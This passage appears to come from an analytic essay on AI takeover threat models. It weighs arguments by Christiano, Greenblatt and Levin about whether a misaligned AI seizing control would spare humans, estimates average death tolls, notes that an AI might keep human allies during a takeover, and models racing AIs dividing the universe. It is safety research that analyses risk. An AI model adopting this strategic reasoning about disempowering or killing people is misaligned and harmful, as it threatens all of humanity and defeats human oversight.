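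Christiano estimated that even a moderately advanced civilisation could keep the chance of serious trouble from humanity much lower than one in a billion by spending much less than a trillionth of its resources on guarding people. The remaining risk might still matter, because a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything is as large an expected loss as five and a half years of delay. The risk would have to be considerably lower than one in a billion before the galaxies lost to delay became the AI's main concern.

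John Clark Levin, responding to Greenblatt's notes, thinks people are unlikely to die passively as a by-product of industry. They would see the oceans heating up and fight back desperately. Either they would defeat the AI before it gained a decisive advantage, or it would exterminate them to end the threat. Levin argues that industry could kill billions as a side effect only if the AI disempowered everyone almost instantly. The AI would also have to care enough about people to choose a less efficient takeover that spared them, but not enough to avoid killing billions of them afterwards.

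He therefore expects a takeover to kill either relatively few people or nearly everyone. He compares this with fatal airliner crashes, where about half kill everyone on board and few kill around 50% of them. His estimates imply that an AI takeover would kill about 89% of people on average, compared with Greenblatt's 50% or so.

Levin's objection is strongest against an AI that starts its industrial expansion while people still have armies and working power grids. An AI that had already secured control would face much less resistance, though it would still have to move billions of people into shelters, and any who refused would add to the delay. The combination of motives he describes may also be less of a coincidence than he suggests. Redwood Research's notes point out that an AI might find it useful to kill fewer people during a takeover, for instance to keep human allies for a while. It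 could then gain full control with most people still alive, even if it hardly cared about them.

In a race between AIs, how much each one gets depends on its speed relative to the others. Suppose two equal AIs will divide the universe in proportion to their industry, both double their industry every six months, and one pauses for two months to house people. Its industry falls to 79% of its rival's, and its share of the universe falls from 50% to 44%. It loses more than a tenth of what it would have had, nearly four billion times as much as it would lose to cosmic expansion in two months. Greenblatt therefore counts a race between AIs that cannot coordinate as another case in which a slight wish to spare people might not be enough. If the AIs could agree to accept the same delay, their shares would stay the same and they would lose only the galaxies that cosmic expansion put out of reach in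 that time.
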